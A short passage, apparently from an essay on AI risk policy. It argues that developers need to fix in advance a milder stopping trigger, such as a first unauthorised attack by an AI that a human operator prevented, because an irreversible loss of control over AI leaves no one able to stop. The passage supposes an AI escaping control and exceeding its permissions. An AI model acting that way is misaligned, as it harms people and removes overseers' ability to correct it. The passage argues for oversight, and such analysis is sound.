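Finally, people have to survive the first event and still be able to stop. The six men in London were in a hospital, and their reactions ended the trial. An irreversible loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to stop. Showing by experience that its hazard is below 1 in 1,000 per year would also take 3,000 years without such a loss. A developer therefore has to stop at a milder event, such as the first unauthorised attack that only a human operator prevented. It should choose that event before the step begins, because afterwards there will be commercial pressure to dismiss it.
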